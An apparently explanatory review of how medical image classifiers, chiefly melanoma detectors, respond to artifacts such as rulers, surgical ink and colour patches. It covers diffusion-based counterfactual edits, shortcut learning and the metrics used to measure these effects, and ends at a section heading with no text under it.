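# Robustness of medical image classifiers to diffusion-generated perturbations and artifacts

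## Medical image classifiers, diffusion models and ways of altering an image

A medical image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image of part of a patient's body and returns a score for one or more diagnoses. Its developers train it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, and it learns whatever features of those images tend to appear with the disease. A classifier is robust if its answers stay the same when an image changes in ways unrelated to the disease. Some researchers now test this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step and can therefore generate new images or alter existing ones.

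*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tests one of the simplest alterations, adding a scale bar to a picture of a skin lesion. The researchers started with pictures of 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers, making six altered versions of each picture. They then ran all 910 images, including the originals, through a commercially available classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a scale bar, the classifier flagged 13 of the 107 moles as melanoma. With four of the six bars it flagged more than half of the moles, and with the worst bar it flagged all of them.

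Winkler and colleagues did not need a diffusion model, because pasting a scale bar onto a photograph is easy. Diffusion models are useful for much harder edits, such as removing a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray while leaving the drain in place.

### What a classifier returns

The last layer of the network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the logistic function turns a logit z into a number between 0 and 1:

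p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

People read p as the probability of disease, though nothing guarantees that 70 out of 100 lesions with a score of 0.7 are malignant. A threshold then converts p into a yes-or-no prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction changes when the logit crosses zero. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 when their classifier detects a single disease, but tune a threshold for each disease on separate data when it detects 15 at once.

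Studies of altered images often report the change in the logit, which can show an effect even when the predicted class stays the same. Suppose an edit adds 3 to the logit. A lesion that started at −2 goes from a probability of 0.12 to 0.73, and its predicted class changes. A lesion that started at −8 goes from 0.0003 to 0.007 and keeps its predicted class, although its logit changed by the same amount. However, logits from different classifiers have no common unit. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained one network on shuffled diagnoses as a control. Its logits on real images had a standard deviation of 0.12, against 2.1 to 3.4 for their real melanoma classifiers. Because a shift of one logit would be very large for the control and modest for the others, they also divide each effect by the classifier's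 own standard deviation.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it calls healthy. Winkler and colleagues tested a classifier that, on unaltered images, correctly identified 20 of 23 melanomas, a sensitivity of 87.0%, and 94 of 107 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Because there were only 23 melanomas, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 67.9% to 95.5%. Lowering the threshold for calling an image melanoma increases both the number of melanomas detected and the number of false alarms, so either measure is not very informative without the other.

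AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.953 on images without scale bars. Four of the scale bars reduced specificity, but only two of them lowered the AUROC significantly. This would be expected if some bars raised every score by a similar amount, which would push moles over the threshold but still leave melanomas ranked above them. Reporting only specificity or only AUROC can therefore hide a failure or exaggerate it.

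Sensitivity and specificity can also move in opposite directions. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* describes a skin classifier that was trained on magnified images and tested on ordinary close-up photographs, with its threshold at 0.5. Sensitivity fell from 88.2% to 60.5% while specificity rose from 69.0% to 79.4%, because most scores were lower. The AUROC also fell, from 0.866 to 0.780, so the ranking was worse. This difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on is called dataset shift.

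### Dermoscopy and the skin datasets

Those magnified images come from dermoscopy, which uses an instrument to show skin structures from the surface down to the upper layer of the dermis. Doctors need training to use it. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* reports about 90% sensitivity and 59% specificity for an experienced reader. One aid is the 7-point checklist, which scores seven features of a lesion: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures.

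Most of the skin experiments draw on a few public collections:

- ISIC, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, has released several editions; the 2020 one has 33,126 images, 584 of them melanomas.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 dermoscopic images.
- PH2 has 200, made up of 80 common moles, 80 atypical moles and 40 melanomas, with expert notes on their dermoscopic features.
- Derm7pt comes with expert labels for the items of the 7-point checklist, and includes ordinary clinical photographs as well as dermoscopic ones.

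Melanomas make up less than 2% of the images in ISIC 2020. Accuracy is a poor measure on this dataset because a classifier that labeled every image benign would be right more than 98% of the time.

The pictures also contain artifacts, meaning anything visible that is not part of the patient's disease. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) work with seven types: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. They measured a correlation of 0.14 between rulers and melanoma in a random split of ISIC 2019. This correlation is weak, but a network can still learn to use it during training. A feature that is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

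### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that most later work builds on. It starts by ruining images. Take a training image x_0 and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε over T steps, where T = 1000. The noisy image at any step t has a closed formula:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here β_t is the amount of noise that step t adds, α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t. Ho and colleagues increase β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the weights on image and noise are about 0.95 and 0.32 at step 100, and about 0.28 and 0.96 at step 500. By step 1000 the image's weight is 0.006, so practically only noise remains.

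A neural network ε_θ then learns to undo this. Training picks an image, a step and a sample of noise at random, builds x_t from the formula, and asks the network to predict the noise from x_t and t alone. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Once there is a noise estimate ε̂, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

From heavy noise this single guess tends to be blurred, so generation proceeds in small steps. It begins with pure noise x_T, and at each step it subtracts a portion of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise:

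x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) (x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)) ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

where z is new Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its size. A thousand rounds of this produce an image that looks like the training data and need not match any one picture in it.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, usually shortened to DDIM, removed the fresh noise. Their step re-mixes the two estimates at the next, lower noise level:

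x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) ε̂

Sampling is now 10 to 50 times faster, and the same starting noise always gives the same image, which matters more for editing than the speed does.

Running diffusion directly on the pixels of a large image takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moves the process into a compressed space. An encoder E turns the image x into a smaller grid of numbers z = E(x), called the latent. Diffusion runs on z, and a decoder D turns the result back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid.

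Compression has a price that matters in medicine. The encoder and decoder throw away detail that people would not notice, and nobody can assume that this spares a hairline sign of disease. The remedy is to measure it with an identity reconstruction, an image that goes through the generative model with no edit requested. Write f for the classifier's score. Then

f(edited) − f(original) = [f(edited) − f(reconstructed)] + [f(reconstructed) − f(original)]

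The second bracket is the effect of the diffusion model itself. A study that reports only the left-hand side may attribute the decoder's effect to a ruler.

### Telling the model what to change

A user can steer generation with a condition c, most often a sentence. In Rombach and colleagues' design, a text encoder turns the sentence into vectors, which the denoising network uses through cross-attention. Each position in the image grid computes how relevant each vector is and takes in a weighted mix of them. The condition can also be numeric. For example, Rahman and colleagues give their dermoscopy model seven numbers, one for each item of the checklist.

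On its own, conditioning tends to be too polite. An early way to strengthen it was classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier's gradient pushes each denoising step towards the wanted class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that this looks a lot like an adversarial attack on that classifier. Their alternative trains one network with the condition and, some of the time, with the condition blanked out. At sampling time it extrapolates from the blank prediction through the conditional one:

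ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, c) − w ε_θ(x_t)

Setting w = 0 gives ordinary conditional generation, while a larger w makes the images match the request more closely but reduces their variety. The method uses no classifier gradient.

To edit a real image, a diffusion model has to start from that image. One way is to add noise up to an intermediate step and denoise from there with a new condition. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the patient's original image. Another way is inversion, which runs the deterministic DDIM steps backwards to find the starting noise that would regenerate the image. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) describes the reversed step as mixing the current estimates at the next higher noise level instead of the next lower one. Generating from the recovered noise with the same condition gives nearly the same image,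 while using a different condition gives an edited one.

In *RadEdit*, a method for editing chest X-rays, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues note that DDIM inversion with a changed prompt can also alter the shape, size or position of structures unrelated to the requested edit. They use a variant that stores a separate noise vector for every step, which preserves the original structure better.

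Masks give firmer control. In inpainting, a mask M marks the pixels to keep, and the model fills in the rest. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, do this with an ordinary diffusion model and no retraining. At every step they take the known region from the original picture, with noise added to the matching level, and the unknown region from the model. The formula is easy to read in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a physics paper that uses RePaint to fill in dead areas of a particle detector:

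x_{t−1} = M ⊙ x_{t−1}^known + (1 − M) ⊙ x_{t−1}^generated

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. RePaint then adds a step's worth of noise back and repeats, several times over, so that the two regions settle into each other without a visible seam.

RadEdit uses two masks. It applies guidance only inside the edit mask, and after every step it restores the original content inside the keep mask. Elsewhere, the model may make small unguided adjustments to keep the image consistent. RadEdit includes the keep mask because diffusion models also learn shortcuts. Drains and collapsed lungs occur together in the training X-rays, so a model prompted to remove one may well remove both.

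### Corruptions, edits and attacks

There are three broad ways to alter a test image, and their results answer different questions.

Ordinary corruptions include blur, random noise and compression. The experimenter chooses a type and strength and applies the corruption to every image, without using any knowledge of the classifier. This tests how well the classifier performs as image quality drops, which matters to clinics with old cameras, but it reveals little about which image features the classifier relies on.

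A generative edit uses a generative model to add, remove or alter one chosen feature, without optimising the change against the classifier under test. The edit is used to test whether the classifier's score depends on that feature. The result is a counterfactual image, such as the same lesion without the ruler. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) is a borderline case, because its method uses a classifier's gradient to steer the edits. However, that classifier only detects the ruler, pacemaker or drain. The diagnostic classifier isn't used until the edited image is finished, so a change in its score is evidence about the edited feature rather than the result of a search for the classifier's weak spots.

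An attack uses the classifier's own output to search for a change to the image that makes the classifier's answer wrong. A pixel-level attack adjusts the pixel values directly, usually within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and so tests how small a change can cause an error. A diffusion attack searches through the images that a diffusion model can produce. Pal and colleagues, for instance, test whether an image that still looks like a real radiograph can fool the classifier. They encode an X-ray, add noise, denoise it under a text condition and decode it, and they tune the text encoder until the classifier errs.

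A 90% attack success rate means that a search found an alteration that made the classifier wrong on 90% of the images. In a clinic, where nobody is searching for such alterations, the error rate could be below 1%. The average effect of a generative edit is a better guide to everyday risk, provided that the edited feature occurs in routine images.

### Is it still the same diagnosis?

A changed prediction counts against a classifier only if the altered image deserves the same diagnosis as the original, a condition called label preservation. If an edit meant to change skin colour also darkens the lesion until a dermatologist would call it melanoma, a higher melanoma score is correct. Some edits change the disease deliberately, as when RadEdit removes a collapsed lung. The correct diagnosis then changes too, and evaluators need to check that the edit removed the disease and left the rest of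 the image unchanged.

Every experiment of this kind has two results, whether the classifier failed and whether the generated image changed more than intended, and the first can't be interpreted until the second is known. For example, when Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation in their dermoscopy model, a separate network's scores for checklist features rose more for blue-whitish veil than for pigmentation. Weng and colleagues warn that their own method sometimes changes more than its target, and that a generator can alter signs of the disease along with the shortcut.

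Many papers offer similarity scores as reassurance. Three are common:

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and averages the results. Identical images score 1.
- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the internal features. Identical images score 0.
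- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of images. It summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features in a pretrained network and computes ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Lower is closer.

None of these metrics measures whether an edit preserves the diagnosis. SSIM is averaged over the whole image, and disease is often small. If a nodule touches 2% of the windows and an edit reduces SSIM to zero there but leaves the other windows unchanged, the image still scores 0.98. LPIPS uses features from a network typically trained on everyday photographs, and that training did not require it to detect signs such as a faint line at the edge of a lung. FID compares two sets of images rather than each image with its original, so if a hospital's X-rays were reassigned to the wrong patients, the FID between the old archive and the new one would be exactly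 zero.

Pal and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, and their data support it. Averaged over their tasks, the diffusion attack had the best SSIM (0.908), LPIPS and FID of the four attacks they compared. But a clinician's interpretation stayed the same for only 73.8% of the altered images from the multi-disease task. For roughly a quarter of those images, the attack may therefore have changed the apparent disease as well as the classifier's output.

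The better test is to show a doctor a mix of altered and untouched images without revealing which are which. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes such a test for mammograms in which a diffusion model had painted healthy tissue over the lesion. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these and 30 real healthy mammograms on a five-point scale, first for how real the whole image looked and then for how healthy the tissue in the marked region looked. The real mammograms, like the altered ones, often scored only 2 or 3 for realism. Without the real images for comparison, readers would have attributed the low scores to the diffusion model.

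## How rulers, ink and other artifacts change melanoma scores

When doctors photograph a lesion, they may lay a ruler beside it to record its size or mark the skin with surgical ink to show where it is, and they probably do both more often when the lesion worries them. Dark corners in the image, which come from the round lens of the dermatoscope, can also correlate with the diagnosis. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* that a doctor can usually zoom in until the corners leave the frame, but not when the lesion is too large to fit. Large lesions are more suspicious, and in the ISIC images the researchers started from, more melanomas than other lesions had dark corners.

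*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found dark corners in 9,187 (36%) of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Buler, Buler and colleagues, 2026) released 57,630 artifact labels for an ISIC 2018 dataset and found that artifact rates differ significantly between lesion types.

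A network that learns from such images has a reason to use the artifacts. Classifiers usually train on a loss called cross-entropy, which is lowest when the logit equals the log of the odds of melanoma given everything in the picture. Suppose, for simplicity, that within each diagnosis the artifact a appears independently of the lesion's appearance l. Bayes' theorem then splits the ideal logit into a sum:

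logit = log [P(M)/P(B)] + log [P(l|M)/P(l|B)] + log [P(a|M)/P(a|B)]

where M is melanoma and B is benign. The last term is the shortcut. Say ink appears in 6% of melanoma images and 2% of benign ones. Adding ink to a picture changes the last term from log(0.94/0.98) = −0.04 to log(0.06/0.02) = 1.10, so the logit rises by 1.14. A lesion that scored 0.30 without ink scores 0.57 with it.

If melanomas make up 20% of the images in this example, the correlation between ink and melanoma is only about 0.1. A rare artifact can therefore have a weak correlation with the diagnosis and still change the score a lot when it appears. Studies disagree about how strong the correlations are. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues that found a strong correlation of black frames and ruler marks with the type of lesion. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020),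 in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, and found only modest correlations. They suggest that networks may add up many weak clues, but think it more likely that networks rely on differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

Networks can easily detect these artifacts. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise each one, and on ISIC images the AUROC was 0.982 for both rulers and patches and 0.978 for ink. Gel bubbles were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.853.

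To test whether a diagnostic network would use artifacts such as rulers and ink, researchers built "trap sets", which strengthen the link between artifacts and diagnosis in the training images and reverse it in the test images. One network had an AUROC of 0.447 on the trap test, so it ranked benign lesions above malignant ones slightly more often than not. The same network reached 0.722 on dermoscopic images from the Atlas. The link is much weaker in ordinary datasets, so this result shows what networks can learn when it is strong. Measuring what a normally trained classifier has learned requires a different test.

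### The same lesion with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without surgical ink (gentian violet) on the skin. They ran the pictures through a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

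With ink, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as false alarms among the 107 moles rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because the classifier detected one more melanoma. The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the ink mostly raised the scores of moles and melanomas together. A clinic could compensate with a higher threshold if every photograph contained ink, but not if only some did.

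The researchers suspected that ink had been more common on the melanomas in the training data, but outsiders can't check because the network and its training data are proprietary. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) altered the ISIC training set to give their own classifier a similar bias. They removed images of benign lesions marked with ink and added extra copies of images of malignant lesions marked with ink. They did the same with rulers.

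Two photographs of the same lesion may differ slightly in angle, lighting and the pressure of the lens on the skin. These differences are unlikely to have caused the 41 extra false alarms, but the third part of the experiment, in which the researchers cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink, shows that side effects can be large. Specificity on the cropped images was 97.2%, or three false alarms, which is 14 fewer than on the photographs that never had ink. Cropping must therefore have done more than remove the ink. It also enlarges the lesion in the frame and cuts away the surrounding skin and anything else on it. Someone who compared only the marked and cropped images would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

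Scale bars can be added digitally, without a second photograph, so the images in each pair in the same group's scale-bar experiment differed only in the pixels that the bar covered. The abstract, reprinted in Physician's Weekly, gives AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.520 for the two bars that reduced it significantly. The second figure is close to chance, so the classifier could hardly tell melanomas from moles with that bar, which must have done more than shift all the scores upwards.

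A bar pasted into an image might not affect a classifier the same way as a ruler lying on the skin. Winkler and colleagues compared the two and, according to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, found no statistically significant difference. That's reassuring, although a test with few images can easily miss a real difference.

### Hiding the lesion

Another approach is to hide the lesion and test how accurately a network can still diagnose it. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues gradually removed information from the images and measured the networks' performance at each stage.

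The 2020 paper by Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeats the experiment with one more step. Everything outside the lesion counts as background, and they replaced each background pixel with the same pixel from the average training image. Skin texture, rulers and dark corners in the background all disappear, and every picture gets the same surroundings. The AUROCs on ISIC images were:

| Image given to the network | Original background | Background replaced |
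|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion hidden, skin visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A network that gets an AUROC of 0.711 with the lesion under a black box is clearly using something other than the lesion's colour and texture. Replacing the background lowers the AUROC to 0.598, so much of the useful information was in the strip around the box. Lesion size and position may partly explain why the score is still better than chance. When Bissoto and colleagues examined which images their box-trained networks treated as similar, size and position mattered far more than for a network trained on complete images.

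These figures do not measure the share of a diagnosis that comes from shortcuts. The researchers trained new networks on images with the lesions hidden, so those networks could learn only from the remaining clues. A network trained on complete images may ignore those clues because the lesion itself is more informative. Some of the clues are also legitimate, since dermatologists consider a lesion's size, and the surrounding skin may provide real context.

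A network trained on ISIC and tested on a second dataset, the Atlas, had an AUROC of 0.715 with the largest box, practically the same as on ISIC itself. A quirk of one archive would be unlikely to carry over so well. The network was probably using something that both collections share, such as lesion size or common habits in how doctors take pictures.

### Pasting in patches and painting them out

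Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied an unusually clear shortcut. In the ISIC images they downloaded, 8,973 of 19,298 benign lesions had a coloured patch (a round sticker used for colour calibration) beside them, but none of the 2,506 malignant lesions did.

In the formula above, the artifact term for a patch is the log of zero, or minus infinity, so an ideal learner would take any patch as proof that the lesion is benign. The absence of a patch adds about 0.6 to the logit for melanoma, because all of the malignant images lack one, compared with about 54% of the benign images.

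Nauta and colleagues trained a common network, VGG16, on these images without any correction. With a threshold of 0.4, its specificity on the test set was 0.750 overall, but it was 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.537 on those without. A clinic that doesn't use the patches would therefore have seen a much higher false positive rate than the test set average.

They then altered the test images in both directions:

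- They pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, leaving out cases where the patch overlapped the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191.
- They painted over the patches in benign images with artificial skin, using an inpainting network that is not a diffusion model. Specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788.

Specificity after the repainting was still much higher than the 0.537 measured for benign lesions that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches tended to be next to lesions that were easier to recognise as benign.

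To check whether the classifier was reacting to the artificial skin itself, the researchers also painted over random areas in images without patches. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559. This control therefore lowered melanoma scores slightly, whereas painting over patches raised them, so the artificial skin can't explain that increase. Some of the larger drops in score occurred where the repainting had covered part of the lesion, and a few where it had covered a ruler.

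To check whether the pasted patches lowered the melanoma score by hiding something important, the researchers filled the same areas of the malignant images with artificial skin instead. The large drops in the score disappeared, so the patches had caused them, not their location.

The learned link between patches and benign lesions explains only part of the fall in sensitivity. A second network could not learn this link because the researchers had painted the patches out of its training images. Pasting in patches still reduced its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Nauta and colleagues think the patches may have been too unlike anything in its training data. If the two networks are otherwise comparable, the patches' unfamiliarity accounts for about 0.33 of the original 0.70 drop, and the learned link accounts for the rest.

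Dark corners are harder to study because they correlate with lesion size. Pewton and colleagues report that two of them had earlier found a bias towards melanoma in images with large dark corners. For their new study, they assembled a test set of 4,124 images with dark corners, with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions at each corner size. The presence or size of a dark corner doesn't help with diagnosis in this set, so a classifier that relies on it will lose accuracy.

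Pewton and colleagues trained one network on images without dark corners and two on the same images with artificial corners, which either had a hard black edge or faded into the skin through a Gaussian blur. Both types were equally common in melanomas and other lesions. Training on them improved results on images with real dark corners, mostly by increasing specificity, and they conclude that the networks learned to ignore the corners. I would be more cautious about that conclusion if sensitivity did not also improve, because lower melanoma scores across the board would produce a similar pattern. In slides for an ISIC workshop, the group reports that the hard-edged corners gave better sensitivity than the faded ones but did not outperform the clean training set.

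### Adding artifacts with a diffusion model

Photographing, cropping and pasting each limit what a researcher can test. Using real ink requires a patient and a second photograph, and a pasted object may have edges and lighting that don't match the skin. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, use a diffusion model to edit images rather than attack the classifier, adding one isolated artifact at a time. This gives them a controlled pair of images, with and without the artifact, on which to compare the classifier's outputs.

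A study of artifacts in ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 found that classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to other artifacts. Bissoto and colleagues found that these three were also the easiest for a network to detect. This makes sense because a network can only use a clue it can detect. But an easily detected artifact affects the network only if it also correlates with the diagnosis in the training data or is so unfamiliar that it disrupts the network's predictions.

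The three artifacts can shift melanoma scores in different directions. Ink and scale bars raised scores in the experiments by Winkler's group, while coloured patches lowered them in Nauta's. A falsely raised score can lead to a needless referral, and a falsely lowered one to a missed cancer. The direction needs to be reported separately for each artifact because an average over all of them could be near zero even if each one causes errors.

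Paired images are especially helpful with a dataset as small as PH2, which has only 40 melanomas. If a classifier finds 36 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%. Comparing two separate groups of this size would miss all but very large effects. Comparing each lesion with itself removes the variation between lesions, so much smaller effects can be measured.

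Jin and Ghassemi also tested which parts of an image matter, using boxes to separate the lesion from its background. Training on whole images gave better results than training on either part alone. This fits the earlier experiments on hidden lesions, where the surroundings contained useful information, but it doesn't show how much of that information is medically sound.

Their other test separates an image by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones only a few pixels wide. A low-pass filter H keeps the broad waves and discards the fine ones:

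x_low = F⁻¹(H ⊙ F(x))

A low-pass filter leaves a blurred picture with the overall colours and general shape of the lesion. A high-pass filter keeps edges, hairs, ruler tick marks and the fine lines of a pigment network. Jin and Ghassemi found that low-frequency features were essential for predicting melanoma.

The frequency split doesn't separate medical signs from artifacts, because the colour of a melanoma is mostly low-frequency, and so are dark corners and washes of purple ink. If overall colour matters so much, a diffusion model used to test a classifier could change the score by slightly shifting the colour of the whole image, even when the ruler it adds looks perfect.

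*MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024), an earlier method from the same group, uses diffusion inpainting to counter shortcuts, so it is a defence rather than a test.

### Simulated skin

A diffusion model has to learn what a ruler on skin looks like, ideally from thousands of pairs of photographs that are identical except for the ruler. Hardly anyone has such pairs, so Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues make them by computer simulation in *OASIS*, a 2026 paper from the US Food and Drug Administration.

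The simulator builds a three-dimensional model of a block of skin, with its layers, blood vessels and hair, and grows an artificial lesion in it. It then adds the artifact and calculates how light would travel from the scene to a camera. It represents a ruler as rectangular markers near the edge of the image, and a dark frame as a black ring under the camera. Because the artifact is in the scene before the image is made, it receives the same light as the skin. The simulator also produces a mask that marks the artifact's pixels and a version of the image without the artifact.

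The dataset has 48,642 images, with five types of artifact: calibration charts, rulers, dark frames, hair and blood vessels. It has no surgical ink, even though ink strongly affected the classifier in Winkler's experiment. Blood vessels are also an awkward choice for testing diagnosis, because vascular structures are one of the seven features on the dermoscopy checklist and adding them could change a dermatologist's diagnosis.

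Sizikova and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions. The model could not draw these artifacts on photographs of patients before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it could add all five with little visible change to the rest of the picture. The transitions looked smoother than in images where other researchers had inserted dark corners directly into the pixels. The model also removed frames, hair and vessels well but struggled to remove rulers and calibration charts, presumably because the simulated ones don't look enough like the real ones.

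The simulator can also measure how well a repair method works, because the image without the artifact is known. Sizikova and colleagues tested two standard inpainting methods, Telea and Navier-Stokes, which Pewton and colleagues had also used on dark corners. Sizikova's team scored the repairs by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel error in decibels (higher is better). With Telea, the score fell from 32.5 for tiny dark corners to 28.8 for medium ones, which corresponds to somewhat more than twice the squared error. Removal therefore seems to work worst on large corners, which are the most likely to bias a classifier.

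Sizikova and colleagues tested lesion segmentation, the task of outlining the lesion, and found that adding simulated images to the training data helped most on darker skin. They ran no experiments on diagnosis. A simulated lesion has no biopsy result and doesn't represent any particular disease, so there is no correct diagnosis to compare with a classifier's output. Researchers studying melanoma scores can still use the simulator to train an editing model and check its edits, but they need photographs of real lesions with known diagnoses to test the classifier.

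### Separating the artifact's effect from the edit's

Let x be a photograph of a lesion, x_e the same photograph after a diffusion model has added a ruler, and f(x) the classifier's logit. The paired measure is f(x_e) − f(x). To see what it contains, imagine a third image x*, the photograph that the doctor would have taken if the ruler had really been there and nothing else had changed. Adding and subtracting its logit gives

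f(x_e) − f(x) = [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x_e) − f(x*)]

The first bracket is the effect of the ruler. The second is the effect of the diffusion model's errors and unrequested changes, such as a softer lesion border or a warmer skin tone. Because x* isn't available for an ordinary photograph, the two brackets can't be measured separately.

The identity reconstruction, x_r, lets us estimate part of the second bracket as f(x_r) − f(x). Subtracting this estimate from the paired measure leaves f(x_e) − f(x_r), which is closer to the effect of the ruler. For a fair comparison, x_e and x_r need the same noise level, random noise and number of steps.

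Suppose a mole has a logit of −0.4 (probability 0.40), and an edit that adds a ruler raises it by 0.9 to 0.5 (probability 0.62). With a probability threshold of 0.5, the prediction changes from benign to melanoma. If the identity reconstruction alone raises the logit by 0.6, the estimated effect of the ruler is the remaining 0.3. That would raise the original logit only to −0.1 (probability 0.48), so the ruler by itself would not have changed the prediction. If the reconstruction instead raises the logit by 0.2, the ruler's estimated effect is 0.7, which would raise the original logit to 0.3 (probability 0.57) and change the prediction.

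The identity reconstruction misses any unintended change that appears only when the diffusion model is asked to make an edit. This can be a serious problem with artifacts because diffusion models also learn shortcuts. If ink and melanoma often occur together in the training images, asking for ink may also make the lesion darker or more irregular. The resulting increase in the melanoma score would look the same as an increase caused by the classifier's reliance on ink.

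One remedy is to keep only the pixels that belong to the artifact. With a mask M that is 1 on the ruler and 0 elsewhere, the composite image is

x_c = M ⊙ x_e + (1 − M) ⊙ x

The lesion and the skin outside the mask are now identical to those in the original image. However, there may be a seam at the edge of the mask, and the shadows a real ruler would cast beyond it are lost. A second remedy, which Nauta and colleagues used as a control, is to fill the same area with plain skin. If plain skin changes the score as much as the ruler does, the ruler is not the cause.

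Colour needs a separate check because diffusion models can shift it and classifiers can rely on it. Rahman and colleagues cite an audit by DeGrave and colleagues in which dermatology classifiers used colour balance and background skin texture as well as the lesion's pigmentation. At first, between 78.5% and 84.8% of the test images from Rahman and colleagues' own diffusion model had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. They traced this drift to the average colour of the starting noise, and adjusting the noise to match real images reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. These images were generated from pure noise, and an edit that starts from a photograph should drift less, but the average colours of x_e, x_r and x are still worth comparing because doing so takes seconds.

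Statistical significance alone is weak evidence that an edit affects what a classifier has learned about melanoma. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so the classifiers could not have learned what melanoma looks like, and still found significant responses to their edits. With enough image pairs, even a tiny systematic change in the images becomes significant, so the size of the effect has to be compared with its size in such control classifiers.

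Nauta and colleagues report the mean absolute change in probability, which ignores direction. For their network trained without patches, painting the patches out of benign images gave a mean absolute change of 0.044, but the probability of the correct answer fell in only 40.4% of the images. Most of that 0.044 may come from small changes in both directions, which would largely cancel in a signed average. But a signed average can hide the effect of rulers if they raise a classifier's scores on some lesions and lower them on others, so it helps to also report how many predictions changed in each direction.

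## How generated changes to the lesion itself change melanoma scores

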